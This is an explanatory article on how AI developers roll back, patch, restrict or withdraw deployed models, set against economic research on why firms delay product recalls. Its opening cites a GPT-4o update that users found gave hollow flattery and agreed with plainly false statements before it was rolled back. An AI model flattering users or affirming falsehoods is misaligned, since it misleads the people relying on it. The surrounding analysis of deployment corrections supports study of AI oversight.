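# When AI developers roll back or withdraw deployed models, and what recall research predicts

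## What recalling an AI model can mean

In a product recall, a maker removes or corrects a defective product that users already have. Makers of cars, drugs, medical devices and toys have recalled products for decades, and economists and management scholars have studied when these firms act and why they often wait. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now do something similar. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, updated its model GPT-4o to make it more engaging. Users soon reported hollow flattery and agreement with plainly false statements, and OpenAI rolled the update back within days, according to *M-CARE* (2026), a collection of case reports on misbehaving AI models.

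Cars and chatbots differ most obviously in how the repair reaches the user. Most carmakers ask owners to take the defective car to a dealer, and even when a remedy exists, getting it into every car can take years. Tesla began notifying the owners of 356,309 cars about a rearview camera fault in April 2022. Four years later, about 14% of those cars still did not count as remedied, according to *Recall Annual Report 21V00D* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can load a different version there, and the next question a user types goes to that version. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, according to *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023).

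### The vocabulary

Specialists disagree about what "recall" means. *What Is (and Isn't) a Product Recall?* (Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, 2024), which draws on 510 reports and academic manuscripts and interviews with 25 practitioners, defines it as an organisation's actions, whether voluntary or legally required, to keep consumer goods out of use when they are unsafe or break regulations. Under this definition, the product doesn't have to be returned, and a software update is a recall if it fixes a safety defect. NHTSA also treats such updates as recalls, a position that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has disputed since at least 2014.

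AI fits this definition awkwardly because recall laws apply to goods, and a chatbot on a website looks much like a service. A staff member of the US consumer product regulator told the researchers that "a service cannot be recalled". For AI, then, "recall" describes what a developer does, whether or not any recall statute covers it.

Recalling an AI model can mean any of four actions taken in response to a defect. In a *rollback*, the developer replaces a deployed model or update with an earlier version. In a *patch*, the developer changes the model, its standing instructions or its filters while the model stays in service. A *restriction* also leaves the model running but limits who may use it or what it may do. A *withdrawal* ends access for all users, temporarily or permanently. One incident can involve several of these actions. For example, a developer might restrict a model, patch it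 and then lift the restriction.

*Retirement* differs from recall because it need not involve a defect. Developers routinely end service for old models on a planned date because newer ones have replaced them. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction when they classify responses to AI incidents. They count a measure among corrective and restrictive actions if an incident triggered it, and among ordinary operations if it was planned or recurring.

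Cancelling a release before launch is not a recall either. Recalls are hard to order in large part because they disrupt customers who have built on the model and reveal that it failed. A developer that shelves a model after finding a fault in testing avoids both problems, though it may lose a lot of money. Ending a limited preview because of a defect does count as a withdrawal, even if only a few hundred outside testers were using the model.

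None of the four actions undoes what a model has already done. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) has sent a payment or deleted a file, restoring last week's version of the model does not reverse the payment or recover the file. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, separates reverting a system's internal state from undoing its effects outside. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any rollback mechanism, and mechanisms for undoing outside effects are rarer still. A carmaker cannot undo a crash either, but the word "rollback" suggests a return to how things were, which overstates what the action can do, especially for agents.

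### Hosted and open-weight models

Which of these actions a developer can take depends on how it delivers the model. A *hosted model* runs on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. People use it through an app or a website, and other firms build it into their own products through an API, which lets one piece of software send requests to another. Because every request goes through those servers, whoever controls them can change the answer or refuse the request. If a partner company holds its own copy of the model, the developer needs that partner's cooperation, and O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to secure it in advance.

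The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its weights, the numbers that define it, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. The developer can take down its own download page and publish a corrected version, but it can't switch off copies already on other people's machines. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues limit their framework to hosted models and call the restrictions they discuss "largely unenforceable" for open-source ones.

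### Five kinds of deployment correction

Within that limit, theirs is a detailed account of the options. A *deployment correction*, in their usage, is a step that a developer takes to restrict a model after release, in response to dangerous behaviour or use or to a serious prospect of either. They sort the steps into five kinds:

1. Limits on users. The developer blocks particular people or groups, or cuts access back to a list of approved customers.
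2. Limits on frequency of access. It caps the number of prompts in a given period, the calls a model may make to other software, or the number of users or applications.
3. Limits on capabilities. It filters outputs that look like malware or the genome of a virus, shortens the amount of text the model can handle at once, stops customers from training the model further, tries to train a dangerous skill out of it, or narrows what it may do without a human.
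4. Limits on use cases. It forbids high-stakes applications, offers only narrower versions of the model, or cuts the model off from web browsing and other tools.
5. Shutdown. It takes the model off the market, powers down the machines, destroys the model and its associated data, or bars any relaunch until independent reviewers approve.

Limits on users, frequency and use cases are all restrictions in the vocabulary above, and taking a model off the market is a withdrawal. A limit on capabilities can be a patch, such as a new output filter, or a restriction, such as switching off a feature. Rollback has no entry of its own. It appears as a substitute that the developer can offer after pulling the current model. O'Brien and colleagues caution that where it is unclear that going back would solve the problem, the developer may have to pull earlier versions as well. A rollback fixes a defect introduced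 by the last update but does little for one that was already present in earlier versions.

Developers can combine different kinds of correction. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send each hour, and outsiders then use the model to run a campaign against a small country's government. The company restores the old cap for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and lifts it months later after identifying the culprits. This is a much smaller step than shutting the model down. The paper argues for having a range of tools because a developer whose only option is shutdown will be slow to use it. Some corrections could also start automatically when monitoring crosses a threshold. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists deployment corrections among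 the field's open problems.

A developer with the tools to withdraw a model may still not use them. The most concrete worry *Deployment corrections* raises is that applications other firms built on the model may stop working, which in some industries could lead to deaths. The developer also loses revenue during the outage and may lose customers permanently, since they can switch to a rival's model the same day. Its reputation may suffer, and its contracts may guarantee a minimum uptime or fail to reserve the right to cut off access. A cautious firm that withdraws a model also has no assurance that competitors with similar models will do the same, or that an open-source model won't soon offer the same dangerous capability.

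O'Brien and colleagues suggest remedies for most of these problems, including fallback models, service credits and contract terms that allow for emergencies. They also expect companies to grow more reluctant to withdraw models. Tay and Galactica were withdrawn so soon after launch that hardly anyone depended on them, which makes them a poor guide to what a company would do with a model used in thousands of products. The argument rests mainly on cybersecurity practice and hypothetical cases, and partly on recall research about reputation. It gives plausible reasons why companies might delay a withdrawal but does not measure such delays.

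### The recall clock

The measured delay in a recall depends on which dates are used. Six events can be dated: the defect enters the product, someone first warns of it, the maker learns of it (the *awareness date*), the maker decides to act, it announces the action, and it completes the action. *Time-to-recall* is the number of days between the awareness date and the recall.

Suppose a developer updates a hosted model on 1 March, and the new version sometimes misstates medicine doses in Portuguese. The developer begins rolling back the update on 12 March and tells users the same day.

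| Event | Invented date | Days until the recall on 12 March |
|---|---|---|
| Defect introduced: the update goes live | 1 March | 11 |
| First warning: a pharmacist writes to customer support | 4 March | 8 |
| Awareness date: an engineer reproduces the error | 9 March | 3 |
| Decision: managers choose to roll back | 11 March | 1 |
| Announcement: the rollback begins and users hear of it | 12 March | 0 |
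| Completion: the last server runs the earlier version | 14 March | (2 days after) |

The delay in this same case can be eleven, eight, three or one days, depending on how it is measured. Time-to-recall is three days. A critic could fairly object that the true figure is eight, because the company learned of the defect on 4 March, when its support desk received the message.

Research on car recalls has this problem, because studies start the clock at different points. For *The Recall Decision Exposed*, Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022) took awareness dates from the chronologies that 27 carmakers filed with NHTSA for 2,120 recalls between 2009 and 2018. They found that Toyota took 429 days on average, among the longer times in the industry. An earlier study by Eilert and colleagues put Toyota at 213.91 days, the shortest of any maker it covered. That study counted from the day NHTSA opened a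 formal investigation, so it left out any time before then, as well as recalls that no investigation preceded. The samples and years also differ, so the starting point cannot explain the whole gap. Hora and colleagues, who studied consumer products and had no awareness dates, counted from the day of first sale, which includes the time when nobody knew anything was wrong.

Makers also report their own awareness dates. To check these dates, Astvansh, Ball and Josefy searched 1.6 million consumer complaints to NHTSA for any that described the same defect before the maker said it knew. They found such complaints for 21 recalls, or 1% of the total. This is somewhat reassuring, but the search would not have found other early warnings, such as internal test results or warranty claims. Researchers at Indiana University's Kelley School of Business have urged NHTSA to make carmakers report an awareness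 date for every recall and to publish it in searchable form.

US carmakers must file a recall within five business days of when they knew or should have known of a defect. In practice, according to the law firm Honigman in *Part I Navigating NHTSA*, the five days start when the company's decision-makers conclude that a defect exists, so a firm can spend a year investigating and still file on time.

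With software, the fix can also come before the recall. On 10 April 2026 Tesla's engineers learned that a new software version could leave the rearview camera image blank for up to 11 seconds. Tesla stopped the release that day and sent out a corrected version on 11 April. It formally decided on a recall on 27 April, according to its chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026), and by the time it filed, more than 99.92% of the 218,868 cars had the fix. The regulator's acknowledgement, NHTSA's *Rearview Camera Image May Not Display/FMVSS 111* (2026), gives 3 July as the expected date for letters to owners. The delay for drivers was one day, but a data set built on official recall dates would show about 17 days.

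A hosted model is much more like those Teslas than like a car that needs a new part, so its developer may well finish the repair before announcing it, or never announce it. Outsiders can then fill in few of the six dates. Popchanovska and colleagues worked from 9,705 incident entries, each represented by one news article, and warn that engineering fixes and retraining usually stay in companies' internal records. Press reports will therefore tend to cover highly visible withdrawals but miss unannounced patches, and an average delay computed from them could be too long or too short.

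### Voluntary and ordered recalls

A recall is *voluntary* if the maker decides on it and *ordered* if a public authority requires it, as the US government did in June 2026 when it forced two Anthropic models offline. Most recalls that involve a regulator fall between the two, because agencies prefer pressing a firm to issuing an order. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis report that NHTSA classed 21% of the 25,450 recalls it supervised between 1966 and late 2021 as "influenced", while the US Food and Drug Administration classed 0.34% of its recalls from 2002 to 2020 as mandated or influenced. In the car data of Astvansh, Ball and Josefy, a "mandatory" recall is one that an NHTSA office influenced, whether or not the agency issued a formal order. A recall labelled "voluntary" may also come from a firm that expects an order soon.

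## Economic models of when a firm recalls a defective product

A firm that has found a defect can recall the product today, or wait and face the same choice tomorrow. Waiting keeps a day's profit that the recall would have cost, and it puts off the repair bill, which saves a day's interest. The danger is that a journalist, a regulator or an angry customer reveals the defect first, because a firm that kept quiet then usually loses more than one that came forward. Waiting another day therefore pays if

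m + rK > hP

Here m is the profit the firm keeps by waiting a day, K is the cost of the recall, r is the daily interest rate, h is the chance that outsiders expose the defect that day, and P is the extra loss if they do.

In the three invented cases below, r is 0.0002 a day, or roughly 7% a year. One case is a defect in 400,000 cars, which cost $250 each to repair. Another is an AI update that has made a chatbot worse in a way users are already complaining about, where the earlier version works about as well. The third is a flagship AI model with a defect that few outsiders have noticed, whose developer has no comparable replacement.

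| Invented case | Gain from waiting a day (m + rK) | Expected loss from waiting a day (hP) | Choice | Daily exposure chance above which the firm recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car defect | $200,000 + 0.0002 × $100m = $220,000 | 0.001 × $150m = $150,000 | Waits | 0.15% |
| Rollback of an AI update | $50,000 + 0.0002 × $1m = $50,200 | 0.3 × $5m = $1.5m | Acts | 1% |
| Flagship AI model with no substitute | $20m + about 0 = $20m | 0.05 × $200m = $10m | Waits | 10% |

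Switching off the flagship model costs almost nothing in itself, but the developer waits because it would lose so much revenue. With a 5% chance of exposure each day, the defect will more likely than not come out within two weeks, but the developer keeps waiting because each extra day, considered alone, looks profitable.

The rule covers only one day of waiting, so if the numbers never changed, a firm that waits today would wait forever. In practice, h rises as complaints pile up, m falls as the product ages, and P grows the longer the firm has known about the defect. The rule can also mislead when a much cheaper repair is a week away, because the firm may gain by waiting the whole week even though it would not gain by waiting one day. This kind of arithmetic can show only what a firm gains by delay under stated conditions, not whether managers reason this way or how many recalls are late.

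### Harm that the firm does not pay for

The rule counts only the firm's own losses. Suppose the car defect also does $100,000 of harm a day that the maker never pays for through claims or fines. Adding this to the $150,000 gives $250,000, which is more than the $220,000 gained by waiting, so the recall should happen at once. But if h rises by 0.00001 a day as complaints come in, the maker won't find a recall worthwhile until day 47, and by then other people will have borne $4.7 million of harm.

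The firm's calculation also leaves out some benefits of keeping the product available. When a developer withdraws a hosted model, customers lose whatever the model was worth to them beyond its price, and the developer has no direct reason to count that loss. The firm therefore waits longer than is best for society only if the harm it leaves out is larger than the benefit it leaves out. This is rarely in doubt for a faulty brake, but for an AI model that helps millions of people and endangers a few, someone has to estimate both. Part of m may also be revenue that would go to a rival with an equally good product if the firm withdrew its own, in which case the firm loses sales but society loses little.

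### The sales curve and the slow investigation

The one-day rule takes m as given. Mao, Dong and Lee (2022), in *Before It’s Too Late*, work out where it comes from for a product with a long sales life, such as a car. They use the Bass diffusion curve, a standard description of how new products spread. Some people buy because of outside influences such as advertising and press coverage, and others buy because earlier customers did. If F is the share of eventual buyers who already own the product, the rate of new sales is

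(a + bF)(1 − F)

where a is the strength of outside influence and b the strength of word of mouth. With invented values of 0.02 and 0.4 a year, sales start at 2% of the market a year. Once 40% of buyers own the product the rate is about 11%, and when 90% own it the rate has dropped below 4%.

At some point on this curve, the maker notices a possible defect and investigates. The more effort it puts in, the sooner the investigation ends. If the defect proves minor, the maker only compensates customers. If it proves serious, the maker must recall the product but can choose when. News of a recall reduces sales, so production ends earlier. Delaying the recall lets the maker produce for longer and earn its margin on the extra sales, but every unit sold before the recall will also need the repair, and the government's penalty grows with the time since the investigation ended.

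Mao and colleagues find that a maker will consider delaying a recall when it notices the defect early, when media coverage of the recall would hurt sales badly, and when its margin on each unit is high relative to the cost of recalling one. Early detection matters because most of the sales still lie ahead. The ratio of margin to recall cost has two thresholds. Above the higher one, delay always pays if a recall would shorten the product's life. Between the two, delay pays only if the maker identified the defect early enough in the sales cycle. Below the lower one, the maker may as well recall at once.

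In Mao and colleagues' model, a high recall cost thus encourages the maker to recall, whereas in the one-day rule it encourages waiting. The one-day rule treats K as fixed, so delay affects the recall cost only by saving interest. In Mao and colleagues' model, delay also adds units to the recall, which can easily outweigh the interest saved. If the carmaker in the example sells another 400 defective cars a day, waiting adds $100,000 a day to its repair bill. Unless m already allows for this, the gain from waiting drops from $220,000 to $120,000, which is less than the $150,000 at risk, so the maker recalls the cars.

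The same theory explains why a firm might be slow to investigate a defect. If a firm intends to delay a recall, finishing the investigation early won't make it recall any earlier, and penalties for the delay will start to build up sooner. Its only reason to hurry is the hope that the defect is minor, so the more likely a recall looks, the less effort it puts into finishing quickly. If it is certain that the defect is serious, it makes no effort to speed up the investigation.

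The firm may also prolong the investigation to disguise the delay. A penalty based only on the days after the investigation ends gives it an incentive to do so. The five-day filing deadline for US carmakers has the same weakness, because in practice it runs from the conclusion that a defect exists. Mao and colleagues consider penalising the extra investigation time as well, or imposing a lump-sum fine whenever the regulator finds evidence of concealment. The lump sum is easier to apply because nobody has to establish how long an honest investigation would have taken.

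A 2021 version of *Before It's Too Late* points out that noticing a defect earlier may not lead to an earlier recall. When few units are in use, the firm has little evidence to learn from, and its investigation can take so much longer that it ends later than if the firm had noticed the defect later.

In an early draft of *Product Recall Delay and Product Cycle*, Dong, Lee and Mao (2018) tested their ideas on the US car market. According to Lin (2023), in *A Summary to the Paper "Product Recall Delay and Product Cycle"*, the draft's data covered 529 car models from 27 manufacturers, sold between January 2012 and August 2015, with 15,361 monthly observations. Dong, Lee and Mao used a difference-in-differences comparison to test whether sales of a car model fell after a recall relative to sales of other models in the same months, after allowing for complaints, crashes and casualties. They report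 that only recalls made early in a product's cycle significantly affected its later sales.

This supports the premise that an early recall is expensive, but it is weaker evidence that makers delay for that reason. Makers choose when to recall, so if they delay the recalls they can, the early ones in the data will tend to be those they couldn't delay, perhaps because the defect was severe or already in the news. The severity or publicity may then explain some of the fall in sales. *Two essays on quality management* (Mao, 2020) reports that data from 2012 to 2015 also support the link between a high ratio of margin to recall cost and a long delay. That link could have other explanations too, such as high-margin cars being more complicated and taking longer to investigate.

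The soft drink Apple Sidra is a cruder example. Its maker had 122 complaints about it in July 2018 but did not recall it until November, according to Lin. The fines totaled NT$2.2 million, or less than NT$1 for each of the 2.35 million bottles the company sold between July and September alone.

### Does a high margin delay an AI rollback?

Profit margin matters to Mao and colleagues only because a recall destroys sales. Rolling back a hosted AI model costs its developer very little, so the ratio of margin to recall cost is enormous and, taken literally, their result implies that the developer should always delay. But if the earlier version keeps users about as happy, a rollback loses hardly any sales, and delaying it gains almost nothing however profitable the product is. For AI, the profit that a recall would forfeit is therefore a more useful measure than the margin.

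That number can be very large for a withdrawal, at least if the developer has no adequate replacement. The result on margins therefore applies to withdrawals of lucrative models, but hardly to rollbacks of routine updates.

Hosting also removes one reason to act quickly. A carmaker that delays a recall has more cars to repair each week, but a developer can replace a hosted model on its servers for about the same cost whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million. However, the number of customers who have built the model into their own products does grow. The temptation to wait may therefore be weak in a model's first days and grow as customers come to depend on it, whereas for cars it is strongest early in the sales cycle, when the most revenue is still to come. The quick withdrawals of Tay and Galactica fit this pattern but are only weak evidence for it.

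### Cover-ups and announced investigations

Carmakers can also be slow to recall vehicles even when the repair is cheap. According to *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects* (2020), General Motors knew of a faulty ignition switch as early as 2004 but did not recall the 2.6 million affected cars until 2014, although the fix cost only 57 cents per vehicle. In that paper, Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang study when a carmaker will hide a possible defect from the regulator, and whether it matters that the US regulator announces its investigations while the British one keeps them confidential until it finds a defect.

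The model is a game between the maker and the regulator. The maker privately receives a signal, which may be wrong, that its product is defective, and chooses whether to report it. If it does, the regulator decides whether to investigate immediately. If it doesn't, complaints may still trigger an investigation later, and are more likely to when the defect is more harmful. If an investigation confirms the defect, the product is recalled, and the maker pays a penalty if the regulator also discovers the cover-up. Demand falls during the announced investigation under the US policy, but not under the British policy.

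Cho and colleagues set the numbers to resemble Toyota's recalls over sudden unintended acceleration, for which they estimate an expected harm of $125 per car. If the maker's private signal is fairly reliable (0.8 on their scale from 0 to 1), their profit formulas give these expected losses for every $1,000 the maker would otherwise earn:

| Policy | Loss if the maker reports | Loss if the maker hides the defect | Better for the maker |
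|---|---|---|---|
| US: announced investigation | $41 | $35 | Hiding |
| UK: confidential investigation | $30 | $33 | Reporting |

Reporting a possible defect costs the maker more in the US mainly because the announcement deters buyers. Hiding it is fairly safe in both countries. Even if the defect is real, the regulator has a 25% chance of opening an investigation later and, if it does, a 20% chance of finding the cover-up, so the maker has a 5% chance of facing the penalty.

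Under both policies, makers hide defects that probably exist but would do only moderate harm, because complaints are less likely to bring an investigation. Only the US policy also leads them to hide defects that would do significant harm but may not exist, because they would lose sales over what could be a false alarm. The US regulator is also slower to investigate, since it counts the lost sales as a cost to society. Cho and colleagues conclude that confidentiality usually gives higher overall welfare. Confidentiality doesn't always reduce harm to consumers, because some people buy a car during the investigation that they would have avoided had they known.

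In the main version of the theory, buyers treat the announced danger as certain. If they judged its probability correctly, the expected harm above which US makers in the Toyota example stop hiding a defect would fall from $227 to $165 per car. The paper therefore recommends clearer announcements, perhaps colour-coded by probability, as well as faster investigations and confidentiality for the defects that could do the most harm. As real-world evidence, it notes that most recent high-profile cover-ups came to light in the US. This evidence is weak, since public investigations and criminal cases also make cover-ups easier to discover.

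### Lawsuits and warnings

Heavy liability can also make firms too reluctant to recall products, according to Ben-Shahar (2005) in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*. A recall prevents future injuries and the lawsuits that would follow, but it also acts as an admission that the product was defective. People injured earlier learn what may have hurt them, lawyers start looking for clients, and juries become more willing to blame the design. Bayer faced no lawsuits over its cholesterol drug Baycol before recalling it, and close to 15,000 within a year afterwards.

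Larger damages can make a firm even less willing to recall a product. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10,000 people have already been injured, and a recall would raise the share who sue from 10% to 60%. It would also prevent 1,000 further injuries, of which 100 would have led to lawsuits. The recall would therefore add 5,000 lawsuits and avoid 100. If courts doubled the damages in each case, the firm would lose twice as much by recalling.

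The firm also has less reason to pay for research into the danger, because it has less use for the answer. Ben-Shahar reaches this conclusion by a different route from Mao and colleagues, and their theories differ on which products tempt a firm to delay. Mao and colleagues attribute delay to future sales, so the temptation is strongest early in a product's life, whereas Ben-Shahar attributes it to past users, so a firm with many years of sales has more to fear from a recall. Which effect is stronger for an AI developer depends on whether users can sue successfully. Where they can't, the developer's fear that a recall will look like a confession is mostly about reputation.

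Ben-Shahar proposes reducing liability, partly through the rules of evidence. If a court can't treat a recall as evidence that the product was defective, the recall does less damage to the firm's defence, though its publicity could still bring in new plaintiffs.

Spier (2011), in *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn*, looks at what happens after the maker decides to act. In her theory the maker learns how dangerous the product is only after selling it. Under strict liability it pays for every injury, so it may offer to buy the product back. Customers know that it will compensate them if they get hurt, and return the product only if the offer exceeds what the product is worth to them. The maker chooses its price b so that

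(H − b) g(b) = G(b)

where H is the expected harm per unit, G(b) is the share of customers who value the product at less than b, and g(b) is how fast that share rises with the price. Raising the offer brings in a few more units, but the maker must then pay the higher price for all of them. It therefore offers less than H.

Suppose customers' valuations of a product are spread evenly between $100 and $500, and the expected harm from continued use is $300. Under strict liability, the maker does best by offering to buy the product back for $200, which a quarter of customers accept. But half of all customers should stop using the product, because they value it at less than the expected harm. The buyback saves the maker an average of $25 per unit sold, while the maker and customers together gain $37.50. If contacting customers cost $30 per unit sold, the maker wouldn't offer the buyback, even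 though it would be worthwhile overall. Strict liability therefore leads to too few buybacks, at too low a price.

Spier's solution is a duty to warn, under which the maker is liable only if it failed to give a warning whose benefits justified its cost. Customers who have been warned bear the harm themselves, so those who value the product at less than $300 stop using it. In theory this gives the socially best result, but a court would have to know the danger, the customers' valuations and the cost of reaching them, which Spier calls "heroic assumptions". If buyers can't see how much the maker spent on safety before the sale, the rule also gives the maker too little reason to make the product safe, and strict liability may do better there.

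The developer of a hosted model can cut off every user at once without buying anything back. It could therefore make the opposite mistake to the one Spier identifies, by cutting off users for whom the model is worth more than the risk. In the example, half the customers would be right to keep using the product. This is an argument for warnings and restrictions when the danger falls on the users themselves. It doesn't hold if users can harm other people, as with a model that helps them write malware, because the model's value to its user then doesn't determine whether the use should continue. An open-weight model is closer to Spier's products, since each user decides whether to stop.

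### Reputation and regulators

Williams-Sonoma, an American retailer, once offered customers a full refund of $200 and a $50 gift certificate for a defective gas grill, which is more than a firm minimising its legal costs would have offered. Spier reports that customers returned all but two of nearly 1,000 grills and that the company won public praise. Welling's *A Theory of Voluntary Recalls and Product Liability* (1990) suggests a motive. According to Spier's summary of the published version, a firm that will be selling for many years gains from a reputation for honesty, because customers who trust it to disclose defects buy more later. In this model, holding a firm strictly liable only if it fails to warn produces the best outcome, provided all consumers face the same level of risk.

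A recall can also damage a firm's reputation. In Jovanovic's *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, a defect leads to a recall, and customers take the recall as a sign that the firm put too little effort into quality. The firm's price and value fall, then climb until the next defect. Jovanovic estimates that reputation makes up 8.3% of firm value, and proposes taxing recalls while paying firms a steady subsidy. The tax makes sense if every defect leads to a recall, but it gives firms that can hide defects another reason to do so.

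In *A Model of Product Recalls with Asymmetric Information*, Marino (1997) examines how regulators should order recalls. The firm knows more than the regulator about how safe it can make its products, and imperfect liability leaves it paying for only part of the harm. The prospect of an audit and a forced recall gives it a reason to design a safer product from the start, so Marino treats the power to order recalls as a way to prevent defects as well as remove them. Spier explains that how the regulator should use this power depends on how strong competition is and how well the courts work. According to Cho and colleagues, Hua's 2011 study of recalls and liability found that a firm may still recall too many or too few products even if it bears no liability afterwards.

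### Predictions for AI developers

These theories describe firms that weigh expected profits and mostly sell physical goods. Applied to AI, they give predictions that records of actual cases could contradict:

1. Developers roll back faulty updates faster than they withdraw whole models. The earlier version keeps most of the revenue, so delay gains little.
2. Among withdrawals, delay grows with the revenue at stake and the number of customers who have built on the model. The technical cost of switching it off should explain almost nothing.
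3. Defects that users can see for themselves lead to faster recalls than hidden ones. Flattery in every answer soon becomes public, while a flaw that only a skilled attacker can trigger may stay secret for months.
4. Developers investigate more slowly when they already suspect that the answer will force them to withdraw a lucrative model.
5. If a legal deadline or penalty runs from the end of the investigation, investigations get longer. A deadline that runs from the first credible warning should have less of this effect.
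6. If reporting a possible defect to a regulator leads to a public announcement, developers report fewer serious but uncertain defects than they would in confidence.
7. When many past users could sue but can't easily tell what harmed them, developers prefer unannounced patches to public recalls. Stricter liability could then reduce the number of recalls that outsiders see, even if developers fix just as many defects.
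8. Developers disclose defects sooner when they expect to serve the same customers for years, and later when they need money soon. Among carmakers, Xie (2021), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing*, links maturing debt to longer recall delays. An AI developer about to raise money should show a similar pattern.

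## What recall records show about delay

In the 2,120 U.S. car recalls that Astvansh, Ball and Josefy collected, carmakers took an average of 282 days to issue a recall after learning of a defect. A firm might need nine months to work out why a brake fails, or it might know within a month and wait eight more because it benefits from the delay. Both delays would look identical in the records, so researchers look for patterns that would distinguish them.

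### The carmakers' own dates

A carmaker that files a recall in the US must describe the main events that led to it. NHTSA publishes these chronologies but told the researchers that it doesn't use the text as data, because it is too long and unstructured. Twelve research assistants spent four months extracting the chronologies from 82,785 files. The researchers used the first date in each chronology as the awareness date. BMW's account of one brake recall, for example, begins on 2 June 2009, when a brake disc failed during a drive at one of its factories, and ends on 18 June, when the company decided to recall the cars.

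The makers' chronologies gave an exact first date in 1,239 cases. In 528 cases they gave only a month or a phrase such as "mid-June", which the researchers read as the 15th. In another 353 they used a word such as "early" or "late", which the researchers read as the first or last day of the period. These guesses hardly affect an average of 282 days, but they matter for a recall that took only a week or two.

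The average delay ranged from 124 days at Jaguar to 733 at Suzuki. Delays varied even more within companies. General Motors took from 5 to 2,581 days, or about seven years, over its 198 recalls. Japanese makers averaged 410 days and American ones 168, which surprised the researchers because of the Japanese firms' reputation for quality. Some of this gap could come from how firms write their chronologies. A maker that starts its chronology with the first odd warranty claim will look slower than one that starts with the meeting that opened a formal inquiry, even if both acted equally fast.

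Recalls that NHTSA had influenced took longer than other recalls in nine of the ten years. The gap was widest in 2011, when they took 776 days, compared with 269 for the others. Astvansh, Ball and Josefy suspect that the agency steps in after a maker has stalled. That is plausible, but a defect that is hard to identify would also take longer and lead to more argument with the regulator, even if nobody was stalling.

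Larger recalls were slower too:

| Cars in the recall | Average days from awareness to recall |
|---|---|
| Under 100 | 125 |
| 1,001 to 2,500 | 213 |
| 10,001 to 25,000 | 299 |
| 50,001 to 100,000 | 446 |
| 250,001 to 500,000 | 574 |
| Over 500,000 | 571 |

Firms would produce this pattern if they put off large repair bills, or if they needed longer to trace a fault through several models. Delay may also make a recall larger. If a factory keeps building 500 defective cars a day, a recall of 5,000 cars grows to 55,000 in a hundred days. The table is therefore weak evidence that the cost of a recall makes firms wait.

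The awareness dates come from the makers, who have a reason to choose late ones. When the researchers compared these dates with complaints to NHTSA, they found that 109 recalls had an earlier complaint about the same model and component, but only 21 of those complaints described the same defect. Using the complaint dates instead would lengthen the average delay by just 4.5 days, though the difference can be large in individual cases. One Mazda6 owner reported loose screws in the door latch 700 days before Mazda said it learned of the problem.

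This check offers limited reassurance, because most drivers complain to the maker. For *Unveiling Regulatory Operations*, Damavandi and Astvansh (2024) collected the files on NHTSA's investigations between 2009 and 2021. By the time NHTSA opened an investigation, it had received 44 complaints on average, while the maker had received 222. The earliest warning is therefore more likely to be in the maker's files, which the researchers couldn't search.

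### Why Toyota looks both fast and slow

Toyota is among the slower makers when the clock starts at awareness, but it was the fastest in the 2017 study by Eilert and colleagues, who started the clock when NHTSA opened an investigation. Their data covered 381 investigations, 201 of which had associated recalls. Two invented makers show how the choice of starting point can reverse a ranking:

| | Maker A | Maker B |
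|---|---|---|
| Learns of the defect | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| NHTSA opens an investigation | Day 300 | Day 50 |
| Recalls the cars | Day 400 | Day 270 |
| Delay counted from awareness | 400 days | 270 days |
| Delay counted from the investigation | 100 days | 220 days |

Toyota may have behaved like Maker A, slow on its own but quick once the regulator was involved. Or its slowest recalls may have been ones that NHTSA never investigated, which Eilert and colleagues left out. The averages can't distinguish between these explanations. For a driver, the time since the maker learned of the defect matters more than the time since the investigation began, but the maker can't choose the investigation date.

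Investigated defects are also unusual. In Damavandi and Astvansh's data, NHTSA opened an investigation an average of 1,735 days (nearly five years) after the first related complaint. When a recall followed, the maker had known of the defect for an average of 579 days, about twice the figure for car recalls in general. However, a few investigations that led to many recalls strongly affect that average.

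Eilert and colleagues' most surprising result is that carmakers recalled severe defects more slowly than mild ones. Satish Jayachandran, one of the researchers, offered two reasons (Vath, 2017, *Moore School research finds more severe product issues typically delay recalls*). Nobody inside the firm wants to admit a serious problem, so information about it is shared poorly, and serious problems also take more work to diagnose and fix.

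A third reason could be how cases enter the sample. If a maker recalls a dangerous defect within weeks, NHTSA has little reason to open an investigation, so that recall never appears in the data. The severe defects that do appear are disproportionately ones the maker was slow to recall. Carmakers could therefore be fast with most severe defects and still look slow in this sample. The same study found that brands with better reputations recalled sooner, which fits the theory that firms protect a good name, but this comparison also covers only investigated defects.

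### Toys that have not hurt anyone yet

In *Safety hazard and time to recall* (2011), Hora, Bapuji and Roth had to measure the time to recall from a toy's first sale. They studied 528 US recalls by 216 firms between 1993 and 2008, according to *Shortening the Time Line for a Recall*, a summary in the magazine *strategy+business*. They called a recall preventive if it came before any reported injury or damage, and reactive if it came after.

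Preventive recalls were the slower kind. They came about 750 days after first sale, roughly 150 days later than reactive ones. Design flaws, such as small magnets that a child could pull loose and swallow, took about 130 days longer than manufacturing defects such as lead paint. Toy companies were also slower than the retailers and distributors that recalled toys. (Astvansh, Ball and Josefy, in their summary of this study, describe preventive recalls as the ones with reported injuries, and give manufacturing defects the longer delay. Both are the wrong way round.)

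Hora and colleagues suggest that firms may delay preventive recalls to protect their market value, because investors read them as admissions of guilt, and that an injury then forces the firm to act. But delay is measured from first sale, so preventive recalls could appear slower even if no firm deliberately delayed. Injuries soon after launch expose a defect early, while a toy that has hurt nobody may be on sale for two years before anyone tests it. A recorded delay of 750 days may therefore include only one week in which the firm knew about the defect.

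The result on design flaws also has more than one possible explanation. A firm might delay a recall because it doesn't want to admit that its designers were at fault or reveal design details to competitors. It might also find a design flaw later than it would find lead paint, which often affects several toy firms at once and is easier to trace to a source.

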